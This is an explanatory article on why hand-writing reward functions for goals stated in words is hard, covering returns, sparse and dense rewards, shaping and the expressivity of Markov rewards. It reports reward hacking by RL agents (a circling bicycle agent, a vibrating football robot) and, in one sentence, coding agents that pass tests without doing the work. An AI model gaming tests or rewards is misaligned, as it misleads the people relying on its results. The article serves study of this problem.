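# Writing reward functions by hand for goals stated in words: why it is difficult and what happens when it goes wrong

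## What a reward function is and the two jobs it does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. A reward function is the formula that produces these numbers. In a board game, a designer can take one almost directly from the rules, giving 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Most other goals are stated in words, such as wanting a robot to "clean the house" or a simulated figure to "walk naturally". No sensor measures either of these, so a designer has to pick quantities that a computer can measure and combine them into a formula that stands in for the words. Goals that depend on the meaning of a description are called semantic goals. Reward misspecification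 is any mismatch between the formula and the goal.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) explains that this approach is appealing because it requires relatively little work from the designer. In supervised learning, people label each training example with the right answer, whereas a reward function requires only that someone can score an attempt. The agent may then find solutions that no person knew, which is how a program surpassed the best human Go player in 2016. But the designer controls the agent's behaviour only indirectly. Training finds whatever behaviour scores well under the designer's rule, and that behaviour can be hard to foresee.

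### Agents, policies and returns

Take a robot arm with a gripper, and a cube on a table in front of it. The agent is the program that controls the arm. The environment is everything the agent acts on, here the arm's motors and joints, the table and the cube, whether real or simulated. At each time step, the environment is in some state (the joint angles, the cube's position) and the agent chooses an action, such as a set of motor commands. The environment then moves to a new state, often with some randomness, and the reward function assigns a number to the step. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, written π. The sequence of states and actions in one run of the policy is a trajectory, written τ.

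Training aims at the total over a trajectory, so a step with a poor reward may be worth taking if it leads somewhere better. This total is the return, G. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual definition:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the arm moves towards the cube and earns 0.2, touches it and earns 0.5, then lifts it and earns 1. With γ = 0.9 the return is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.46.

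Discounting keeps the total reward finite when a task has no end, and it favours speed. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting can also make a distant goal worth almost nothing. Roy's rule of thumb is that an agent takes account of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or about 100 when γ is 0.99. With that γ, a reward of 1 that arrives after 500 steps is worth less than 0.01 at the start. The discount factor is therefore part of what the designer specifies, even though it is not part of the reward function.

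Because both the environment and the policy can involve chance, the same policy may earn different returns on different runs. Its overall score is the average it would earn in the long run, the expected return:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

E is the expected value over the trajectories that π produces. If the policy above earns 1.46 on three runs in four and 0.2 on the fourth, where it gets no further than the first step, then J(π) = 0.75 × 1.46 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 1.15. Nobody can observe J directly, so one estimates it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*.

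J ranks every possible policy from worst to best, and training searches for a policy near the top. A different reward function usually gives a different ranking. If the ranking is wrong, a better learning algorithm does not help, because it only becomes more reliable at finding the policies that are wrongly ranked highest.

### True reward, proxy reward and task metric

Three measures of success are easy to confuse, and in practice they often give different results. The true reward is the reward function that would rank behaviour exactly as the designer does. Often nobody has written it down. The proxy reward is the function the designer wrote and the agent trains on. The task metric is what the designer uses to judge the agent after training.

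In the cube task, the true reward would reflect everything the designer cares about, including a gentle grip and no damage to the table. The proxy might add up a few distances and heights. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for automating reward design, uses as its task metric the share of test runs in which the arm holds the cube at the target height for two seconds. This metric is closer to the goal than the proxy is, but it is still a stand-in. The same paper describes an arm that completes the hold while jerking repeatedly. The run counts as a success under the metric, but a person asked whether the arm had moved as expected might give it two out of five.

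For everyday tasks, the true reward can be very hard to define. Knox and colleagues list what a good drive depends on: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the comfort of passengers, and effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to assign each a number and combine the numbers into one. Knox and colleagues looked for a published method of measuring how well such a formula matches the interests of the people it affects, and found none.

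### The reward design problem

If the designer judges the agent by one measure and trains it on another, the natural question is which training reward gives the best result by the designer's measure. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a formal problem. In the notation that later work uses, it reads: from a set of candidate reward functions, choose the R that maximises

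E[F(A_M(R))]

The expression is evaluated from the inside out. R is a candidate reward function, and M is the environment. A_M is the learning procedure, which takes R, trains an agent in M, and returns a policy. F is the fitness, the designer's measure, which gives that policy a single score, such as 0.8 for the cube. E is again the expected value, taken because training depends on chance and two runs with the same reward can end in different policies.

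R affects this expression only through the policy it produces, so it doesn't matter how much reward the agent collects or how closely R resembles F. The learning procedure matters a good deal, since a reward that works for one algorithm may fail for another. The original version by Singh and colleagues was somewhat broader. Their F scored the agent's whole history, including its poor early performance, and they averaged that score over a range of environments.

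One of their experiments shows how much the best R can differ from F. A simulated agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating kept it from being hungry for one step, and fitness was the number of steps it spent not hungry. Drinking did not itself add to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The obvious one, which gave a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best one also penalised thirst, with a penalty of 0.05 for a step spent hungry and thirsty and 0.01 for a step spent hungry only. Every reward function that beat the best purely hunger-based one included a similar thirst penalty. Performance peaked when the two penalties differed by 0.04, and functions that rewarded quenching thirst too strongly produced agents that drank a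 lot and ate too little.

Singh and colleagues could search exhaustively because their world was tiny. Usually F takes a lot of time or computation to evaluate. In *Eureka*, a system in which a language model writes the reward code, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) assume that the designer can learn F only by scoring a finished policy, so each candidate requires a full training run. Plausible candidates can produce very different results. In one run of that system, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reproduces, the language model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button with a simulated robot arm. After a million steps of training under each, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded.

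### Evaluation and guidance

A reward that differs from the designer's own measure of success can produce better results by that measure. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) explains this by distinguishing two roles of a reward function. The function evaluates behaviour by defining what counts as success, and it guides the agent by giving the learning algorithm something to follow. Conventional reinforcement learning uses one formula for both roles, but a formula that is right for evaluation may be useless for guidance.

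In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010), a simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm. Each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer measured success by the number of worms eaten. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it and could not remember which corridors it had just checked. When its reward was the designer's own measure, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate one every 167. Sorg and colleagues then searched for a better reward and found one that gave most weight to taking actions the bird had not taken recently, even though the designer had no interest in this. With that reward, the bird ate a worm about every 13 steps. An agent that properly remembered where it had looked needed about 9.

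The last figure shows that the extra reward helped by making up for something the agent lacked. In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Once it could plan eight steps, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no other reward could improve on the designer's own measure. Bratman and colleagues state the general result that separate guidance helps only agents with limits. Every agent trained in practice has limits, so such guidance can still help.

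They also note that the best reward in a set can never do worse than the designer's own measure, as long as that measure is in the set. This guarantee applies only to the best candidate, which Singh and colleagues found by trying thousands. It doesn't cover a hint that a designer adds by hand, and the hungry agent's reward shows how narrow the useful range can be.

This is why textbooks tend to advise against putting hints in the reward. Knox and colleagues condense the advice to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and allow exceptions only with a thoughtful justification. The thirst penalty and the bird's taste for novelty both break this rule, and both agents did far better as a result. The advice and these results are compatible if the designer keeps the reward's two jobs separate. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping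 reward, which is a hint added to speed up learning, and reporting the return under each. Some hints, such as potential-based shaping, are safer because they provably leave the best policies unchanged.

### Two rewards for lifting a cube

For the cube, the most faithful reward is 1 when the arm has held the cube at the target height for two seconds and 0 at every other step. This reward evaluates policies well but guides learning badly, because an untrained arm moves more or less at random and will almost never complete a two-second hold by accident. A policy that brings the gripper within a centimetre of the cube scores zero, the same as one that waves the arm at the ceiling, so the scores don't favour the first. A reward that is zero at almost every step is called sparse.

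A dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps. The designer might add up three terms, which are closeness of the gripper to the cube (up to 1), contact (1 if the gripper touches it) and height (0 on the table, rising to 1 at the target). Each small improvement then raises the reward, which guides the arm from its first random movements. But the sum measures closeness, contact and height, not whether the arm has completed the hold.

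The table below uses invented but realistic numbers to show what can follow. A run lasts at most 100 steps, at ten steps per second, so a two-second hold takes 20 steps. All three policies grip the cube at step 10, and those that lift it take ten steps to do so. The table leaves out the reward for the approach, which is the same for all three, and ignores discounting.

| What the arm does after gripping | Flag | Sum, if the run ends on success | Sum, if the run always lasts 100 steps |
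|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cube on the table | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Lifts it to the target and holds it | 1 | 85 | 265 |
| Lifts it to 95% of the target height and stays there | 0 | 261 | 261 |

If the run ends as soon as the arm succeeds, success earns the least of the three because the arm stops collecting reward, and stopping just short earns the most. A bonus of 180 points for a completed hold would correct the order, though the right size depends on the length of the run. If the run always lasts 100 steps, the order is correct without a bonus, but the near miss earns within 2% of the full return, so training has little to gain from closing the gap. The formula is the same in both columns, so whether it is a good one depends on whether success ends the run, which the formula does not specify.

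A reward can therefore fail in two ways. The agent may learn nothing because the reward gives it too little guidance, or it may learn something nobody wanted because the reward favors the wrong behavior. Doing well by the proxy but badly by the true reward is called reward hacking, which now has a formal definition. Roy observes that efficient learning and agreement with the designer's intentions often conflict, and the flag and the sum are near opposite ends of that trade-off.

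A reward function can still fail at both jobs at once. Suppose the designer keeps only the height term. Every policy scores zero until the cube leaves the table, so the arm has as little to learn from as it had with the flag. If it eventually finds some reward, it will most likely do so by knocking the cube into the air, and training will then improve the knock. The task metric would be zero both before and after this discovery, so the designer also has to look at the return to tell which failure has occurred. The return stays flat when the agent is learning nothing and climbs when the agent is getting better at the wrong thing.

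## Turning a goal stated in words into a formula

Lifting a cube is a fairly easy goal to write as a formula, because the simulator reports the cube's height at every step. Most goals stated in ordinary language have no such measurement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that optimise proxy rewards, assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly.

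To turn a goal stated in words into a formula, a designer first has to find something to measure and work out what the words leave unsaid. Knox and colleagues describe four further difficulties for driving, and think they apply to many other tasks in the physical world. A good drive depends on many attributes. It affects many people, whose interests differ. Nobody has a rigorous way to tell whether one formula is better than another. And much of the value of a drive comes only at its end, which tempts designers to reward things along the way that usually accompany good driving.

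### Sources of difficulty

A kitchen robot's sensors can measure pixel colours and joint angles, but none of them measures cleanliness directly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers a procedure for turning words into measurable variables. The designer lists the task's objectives, asks why each one matters, and keeps asking until the answers are fundamental. Each fundamental objective then gets one or more measurable stand-ins. In the paper's driving example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time, which trip length in seconds measures well. "Drive smoothly" is about passenger discomfort, and its stand-in is a passenger satisfaction score, which relies on the passenger's own judgement. For collisions, the paper lists peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), but a car that brakes hard to avoid a collision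 also produces high readings.

Shi and Knox assume that some set of measurable variables captures each fundamental objective, and suggest redefining the objective if none does. That advice is reasonable for trip time, but redefining "clean" or "natural" may discard what the designer wanted. Knox and colleagues had the same problem defining passenger experience. A driver who brakes later than a passenger would like can cause a moment of fear even when the car is in no danger, and counting collisions would not capture that fear. Surveys would capture it, but people report their own experience with bias, and a survey after every ride is a nuisance. Whether the passenger books again might be a better measure. Knox and colleagues leave open what one should measure.

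A goal stated in words also leaves most of its conditions unsaid. Someone who agrees to clean a house knows without being told not to throw away the unopened post, wake the baby or bleach the carpet. According to the textbook chapter *Specification Gaming*, stating the complete intention behind a request would also mean stating human values and the cultural context, which people themselves understand poorly. A human cleaner fills in these gaps, but anything the designer leaves out of a formula has no effect on the reward, just as if the designer had decided it didn't matter. Knox and colleagues describe a reward for driving that includes progress towards the destination but not passenger experience. That reward doesn't penalise hard acceleration or sharp jolts, so a car trained on it may well produce both.

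Even if the designer manages to list every relevant attribute, the designer must still combine them into one number, and even a single attribute can be hard to quantify. For progress, Knox and colleagues consider the share of the route covered at each step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway would average 0.5 per trip, and so would one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, yet Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels. Obeying the law is harder to quantify because the penalties include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and possibly time in prison, with no obvious way to convert them to a common unit. Adding the attributes together may also be a mistake. If success means reaching the destination *and* not crashing, no amount of progress makes up for a crash.

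One approach is to express every outcome in money. Knox and colleagues were surprised at how widely this can be applied, because governments already price some outcomes that look hardest to price. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million as the value of a statistical life, a figure for weighing small reductions in the risk of death against their cost. Prices are harder to find for household tasks. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) quote an earlier remark that it is difficult to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

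The right balance between the parts of a goal also depends on whose interests count. Passengers, pedestrians, residents, manufacturers and regulators all have a stake in how a car drives, and Knox and colleagues point out that the right balance may differ between regions, so an ideal design might need many reward functions. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) go further in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, arguing that specifying a reward often amounts to setting public policy. For example, a social media company can reward its recommendation system for the time people spend on the site, while users presumably want to find and share things worth their time.

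Sometimes no formula can match what most of the people it is meant to serve prefer. For example, three regular passengers might rank three driving styles differently. One ranks them fast, smooth, cheap; another smooth, cheap, fast; and the third cheap, fast, smooth. Two of the three prefer fast to smooth, two prefer smooth to cheap, and two prefer cheap to fast. A reward that matched these majorities would have to score fast above smooth, smooth above cheap, and cheap above fast, which is impossible, so any formula the designer chooses will go against at least one majority. Describing each option in more detail doesn't help, because the majority preferences themselves form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) analyses this problem for rewards learned from pooled preferences.

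Finally, the designer has no agreed way to check whether the formula is right. As far as Knox and colleagues could tell, the usual practice is to train agents on a few candidate formulas, watch them, and consider how the formula might have caused any behavior that looks wrong. They know this mostly from conversation, since hardly anyone documents it. But an agent may drive badly because the formula is wrong or because it hasn't finished learning, and a partly trained agent may drive acceptably under a formula that would produce much worse driving with more training. Knox and colleagues propose a set of sanity checks that catch common errors, though passing them doesn't prove a formula correct.

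Late feedback makes the formula even harder to judge, because a reader may not be able to tell the goal itself from a hint, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane.

### A backflip in three drafts

The drafts below are invented examples. A designer wants a simulated human figure to do a backflip. The simulator reports the torso's angle and height and which body parts are touching the floor, so the designer has plenty of measurements to use. Each run lasts ten seconds.

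A backflip is a backward turn, so the first draft of the formula gives one point for each degree the torso rotates backwards and subtracts one for each degree it rotates forwards. A proper backflip scores 360, but a figure that sits down and rolls backwards across the floor five times scores 1,800.

The second draft makes the obvious fix and counts rotation only while the torso is above its standing height. Rolling along the floor now earns nothing. A proper backflip earns perhaps 250, because some of the turning happens near the ground. But a figure that jumps just as high, spins faster and lands on its back while still turning can earn 300.

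The designer therefore writes a third draft, which keeps the height rule and adds a bonus of 500 if the figure is upright on both feet when the run ends. The proper backflip now scores 750, but the figure that spins too fast, crashes onto its back and then gets up scores 800. A figure that stands still for ten seconds scores 500 without any risk, and training could easily settle on this behavior, since most early attempts at a jump would end with the figure on the floor.

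A fourth draft might check that the figure is on its feet at touchdown, and the figure might then land on its feet and topple over. The drafts need not go on forever, since each one excludes the failure that prompted it. But the designer knew from the start that a backflip doesn't involve crashing and getting up, and had no reason to think of that behavior until a draft rewarded it.

### The backflip that people judged

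Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip without writing a formula for one. At intervals, a person watched two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices while the agent controlling the robot trained on the network's current version. The network predicts the person's choice by comparing the total reward it assigns to each clip. If it gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, it predicts that the person will choose A with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards so that the predictions better match the person's choices.

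About 900 comparisons were enough, and they took less than an hour of human time. The robot learned to flip backwards, land upright and do it again. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement that accompanied the paper, adds that the agent needed about 70 hours of simulated experience. It also describes a rival. The researchers spent two hours writing their own reward function for the same robot, which succeeded, but in their words was "a lot less elegant". In essence, the formula they published was:

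reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

Here effort is the sum, over all joints, of the motor command multiplied by the joint's speed. Like the second draft above, the formula has terms for rotation and height but none for landing. It probably worked because Hopper can push only with its one leg, so it could not keep spinning if it fell over. On a figure with arms and a flexible back, the same formula might reward something quite different.

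The backflip comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. It covers one task and one hand-written formula, and the researchers themselves compared the clips and judged which backflip was more elegant. The hand-written reward also worked, after only two hours. But the comparison does show that people could recognise a backflip reliably enough to train an agent to do one, even though a good formula for it was not obvious. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds a research programme on a similar but more general assumption, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour.

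### Hard to write and impossible to express

The network that Christiano and colleagues trained was still a reward function, so a suitable reward for the backflip existed but was hard to write by hand. It does not follow that every goal has such a function. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that anything we mean by a goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

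To test whether a reward can express a goal, we first have to say what expressing a goal requires. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the symbols of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, since multiplying every reward in a task by ten leaves the best policies unchanged. Rewards get their meaning from how they rank behaviour, so the question becomes which rankings a reward function can produce.

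If the goal is a single fixed policy, the reward is easy to write. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the designer can give the agent a reward of +1 whenever it takes the action the desired policy would take, and −1 otherwise. The desired policy is then the best one. But writing this reward requires knowing the right action in every state, and a designer who knew that would have little need for reinforcement learning.

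Abel and colleagues studied richer goals, such as a set of acceptable policies that should all score above the rest. They considered only Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend on the current step and not on anything earlier. They proved that some goals of this form have no Markov reward. In one example with two states and two actions, the goal is to use each action in exactly one of the states.

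A designer might want a robot to paint two posts different colours, one red and one blue, without minding which is which. If the robot's state records only which post it is standing at, a Markov reward can assign only four numbers, one for each colour on each post. R₁ and B₁ are the rewards for painting the first post red or blue, and R₂ and B₂ are the rewards for the second. The two acceptable outcomes earn R₁ + B₂ and B₁ + R₂, and the two unacceptable ones earn R₁ + R₂ and B₁ + B₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, R₁ + B₁ + R₂ + B₂, so no choice of numbers can make both acceptable outcomes earn more than both unacceptable ones. This is still true if the reward for the second post is discounted.

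Goals that no Markov reward can express are not especially rare among random goals. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed, and the share that could fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people don't choose their goals at random, so the experiment gives little indication of how often a real designer would run into the problem. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that builds a suitable reward whenever one exists. It needs the full list of acceptable policies as input, which someone who starts from the words "clean the house" doesn't have. They note that a reward may fail to convey a task described in natural language because the two work at such different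 levels of abstraction.

The painting problem can be solved simply by letting the state record the colour of the first post. The reward can then be 1 for painting the second post the other colour and 0 for matching it. Leike and colleagues give a very general version of this solution. They consider the set of all histories that the user would find acceptable, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. Every few steps, the agent receives a reward if its history belongs to the set. Provided the set isn't empty, the best policy under this reward always behaves acceptably. They offer this as a proof that a suitable reward exists, and say that it leaves practical questions open, including whether a model could represent such a reward, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and apply it correctly to new situations. A designer who works by hand faces an earlier difficulty,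 because somebody has to write the test for whether a history is acceptable, and that test is what the designer was trying to find.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a reward can represent. They start from preferences between histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. Four of their conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice:

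- Completeness: of any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences never go round in a circle.
- Independence: a preference between two options survives when each is mixed with the same chance of a third.
- Continuity: if one option ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it.

Preferences that meet all four conditions can be represented by a number for each whole history. The reward for a step is then the amount by which that step changes the number. This already satisfies the hypothesis in a loose sense, but computing the reward may require remembering everything that has happened. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition: putting the same step before two different continuations may shrink the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, or leave it unchanged, but may not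 reverse it. The painting example violates this condition, because blue is the better continuation after a red first post and red is better after a blue one. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions, as long as the discount factor may vary from step to step.

The conditions rule out some goals that people have. The majority preferences of the three passengers violate transitivity. If someone thinks that justice and mercy cannot be compared, their preferences violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a designer who writes a reward function gives up goals of that kind, perhaps without noticing.

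Hard limits also cause trouble. Suppose a taxi firm wants the fastest trips that keep average energy use within 10 kilowatt-hours. The fast route to the airport uses 12 and the slow one uses 9, so the firm chooses the slow one. If half of all trips are now short ones that use 6, the average is 9 with the fast route and 7.5 with the slow one. Both are within the limit, so the firm switches to the fast route. Its preference between the two routes has changed because of unrelated trips, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues prove the point with a more abstract example. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three further classes of task: those with several objectives, those that are sensitive to risk, and those that concern what the agent would be able to do as well as what it does. A richer state can fix the problem for some of these tasks.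 For instance, an agent that should keep its total reward steady needs to know how much reward it has received so far.

These limits matter to a designer who has a firm constraint or objectives that cannot be traded off, but they do not explain why "clean the house" is hard to turn into a reward function. For most everyday goals, the difficulty is almost certainly in writing the function down. The results of Bowling and colleagues imply that if a household's preferences between days of cleaning, and between gambles on those days, met the four classical conditions, a reward function over histories would exist, even if nobody ever managed to write it down.

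### Goals with an exact test

Some goals are easy to write as formulas. A chess program can check for checkmate by applying the rules to the position on the board, so the designer can give a reward of 1 for a win without worrying that the formula fails to capture the goal. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. Bowling and colleagues provide a Lean version of their main theorem. For these goals, the five sources of difficulty mostly disappear. The state contains everything the goal refers to. Nothing important is left unstated, because the rules already forbid illegitimate ways of reaching the goal. The goal has a single attribute, the people involved agree on what counts as success, and the test for success is also its definition.

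A formula can capture a goal exactly when formal rules completely define what the goal means. The rules of chess define winning, so "win at chess" has an exact test, but "play an exciting game of chess" and "play so that a beginner learns something" have none, though the board and the pieces are the same. In mathematics, a proof checker establishes that a proof is valid for a statement in the checker's formal language, but people must judge whether that statement is the one the mathematician had in mind and whether the proof explains anything. In software, a program's tests cover only part of what its users want, and coding agents have found ways to pass the tests without doing the work.

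Exact tests are less common than they may seem. Leike and colleagues observe that games are convenient for research because they have a score or a clear winner, while tasks such as answering email or running a business do not. According to Roy, most reinforcement learning research reports results on benchmarks with predefined reward functions, so many researchers have never had to specify one.

An exact test also defines only what counts as success. A random string of symbols is almost never a proof, so the test may give an untrained agent as little guidance as the flag for the lifted cube did.

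## When the reward gives the agent too little to learn from

Even if the reward function is exactly correct, an agent learns nothing from it until it receives some reward. Suppose an agent must choose the right one of two doors at each of 20 junctions to escape a maze. A wrong door ends the run, and the reward is 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent chooses at random, so its chance of escaping on each run is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. After a million runs, it still has a 39% chance of never having escaped. With 30 junctions, the chance of escaping on each run falls to about one in a billion.

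As with the reward for a completed two-second hold, every run before the first success earns a return of 0, even if the agent passes 19 junctions, so the agent keeps choosing at random. Extra rewards along the way can greatly shorten the search. If the designer also rewards the agent at every fifth junction, it needs about 32 attempts on average to pass five junctions by luck. An agent that mastered each stretch after one success would escape after about 128 attempts.

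### How often the reward arrives

Robots run into the same problem. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on AI folklore that also collects real failures, cites an experiment in which Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one toy brick on another. With a reward only for the finished stack, the arm never learned the task. With a smaller reward added for grasping the brick, it learned to grasp, but very slowly. With a further reward for reaching towards the brick, it learned to grasp much faster but still didn't learn to stack. It did so only when the reward also rose smoothly with progress through every stage.

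Sparse and delayed rewards still make learning difficult, even with better algorithms. Bahrpeyma (2026) counts them among the central obstacles to efficient learning in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of methods that adjust the reward during training.

But some sparse rewards work well. In the Danish article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, Randløv (1998) describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle from a single signal, a punishment for falling over. At each step the agent received the bicycle's tilt, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing, and it could turn the handlebars or lean. In the first 151 runs its longest ride was 7 metres. On average it fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

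The agent received the punishment only once per run, so it was as sparse as the reward in the maze. But an untrained cyclist falls almost immediately, so the agent was punished on every early run, and the punishment came later when it stayed up longer. Backgammon also provides a useful signal from the start, because every game has a winner even when both players are hopeless. Randløv describes a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro that played against itself, received a reward or punishment only at the end of each game, and came close to expert strength by 1995. A designer therefore needs to know how often an untrained agent will receive the reward, as well as how many steps give one.

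Even when a signal arrives, the agent has to work out which actions led to it. In Randløv's example, the agent turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back, and falls. One of those turns may have caused the fall while another nearly prevented it, and a single punishment doesn't distinguish them. This is partly why learning from sparse rewards is slow. Tesauro's program, for example, needed more than a million games.

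### Scale, penalties and delay

Even when a reward arrives at every step, an agent can learn poorly from it if its parts are on very different scales. Suppose a robot arm loses points in proportion to its distance from a cube and gains 1 point for touching it. If the designer measures distance in metres, a typical movement changes the reward by perhaps 0.05, so the point for touching is easy to detect. In millimetres, the same movement changes the reward by 50, and the point for touching is too small to distinguish from random variation. The overall scale matters too, because in a simple learning algorithm, multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes each adjustment to the neural network 1,000 times larger, which can prevent the network from learning anything.

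Penalties can make giving up score better than trying, until the agent has learned to reach the goal. Suppose a household robot has to cross a landing to reach its charger. It loses 1 point per step to encourage speed, and a run lasts at most 200 steps. Reaching the charger earns 100 points, while falling down the stairs loses 20 and ends the run. A competent robot arrives in 50 steps and scores 50. An untrained robot scores −200 if it wanders for the whole run without finding the charger, but −25 if it falls down the stairs at step 5.

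The designer correctly ranked reaching the charger above every other outcome. But a robot that reaches it in 50 steps with probability p, and otherwise wanders until time runs out, has an expected score of 50p − 200(1 − p), which exceeds −25 only when p is above 0.7. Until the robot can reach the charger on seven runs out of ten, training favours the stairs, and a robot that goes straight to the stairs gets no practice at finding the charger.

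Penalties for effort can make an agent do nothing. For example, a robot learning to walk can avoid the penalty for every failed attempt by standing still. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes an agent that Peter Whidden trained to play Pokémon with a penalty for losing battles. After a defeat, the agent would not press the button that continued the game.

Discounting can also make a correct reward too small to learn from. Suppose a bicycle has to reach a target 1,000 metres away at 2.5 metres per second, and the agent makes ten decisions a second. The ride takes 4,000 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 at the target is worth 0.99⁴⁰⁰⁰ at the start, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so heading for the target is worth almost no more than riding away from it. With γ = 0.9999, the reward is worth 0.67. The higher discount factor makes the target matter, but the agent then has to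 work out how each of thousands of decisions contributed to one distant reward. The right γ also depends on the length of a time step. If the agent makes 20 decisions a second, the ride takes 8,000 steps, and γ = 0.9999 reduces the reward to 0.45.

### Paying for progress

The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for progress by adding a shaping reward, F, to the task's original reward, R. The agent then trains on R + F, but it may find a way to collect F indefinitely without completing the task.

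Suppose a cyclist starts 100 metres from a goal and makes one decision every 20 metres or so. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. The designer adds 1 point for every metre by which the cyclist gets closer, with no charge for moving away. Riding straight to the goal takes five steps and earns 20 points of shaping on each, plus the 10 points for arriving:

20 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) + 10 × 0.6561 ≈ 88.5

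Suppose the cyclist rides in a loop, so that its distance from the goal goes from 100 metres to 80, 60, 80 and back to 100. Each lap takes four steps and gives rewards of 20, 20, 0 and 0, which are worth 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38 at the start of the lap. Each lap is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 times as much as the one before, so circling forever earns 38/(1 − 0.6561), or about 110.5, which is more than the cyclist earns by riding to the goal.

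Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then wanted it to ride to a goal as well. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They attributed this to the reward the agent earned by circling and to the fact that "circles with a certain radius are physically very stable when driving a bicycle". Stability mattered because the agent still had to avoid falling.

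Later accounts have changed the details. *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, an online list of such cases, describes the agent riding in "tiny circles", although the real circles were 40 to 100 metres across. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* wrongly places the circles at the goal.

The same list describes a robot that David Andre and Astro Teller trained to play football. Possession matters in football, so they rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Popov and colleagues had a related problem with their bricks. In one version of the reward, the arm would not stack the brick it was holding, because it would have stopped receiving the reward for grasping before it received the one for stacking. Hints like these are also common outside simple simulations. Knox and colleagues found them in published rewards for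 driving.

### Shaping that leaves the ranking unchanged

The cyclist's loop was profitable because moving closer earned points and moving away cost nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to close this gap in general. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that roughly reflects how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is then

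F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential works like height on a hillside. A walker gains points by climbing and loses them by descending, so returning to the starting point brings no net gain. The factor γ makes this true when rewards are discounted.

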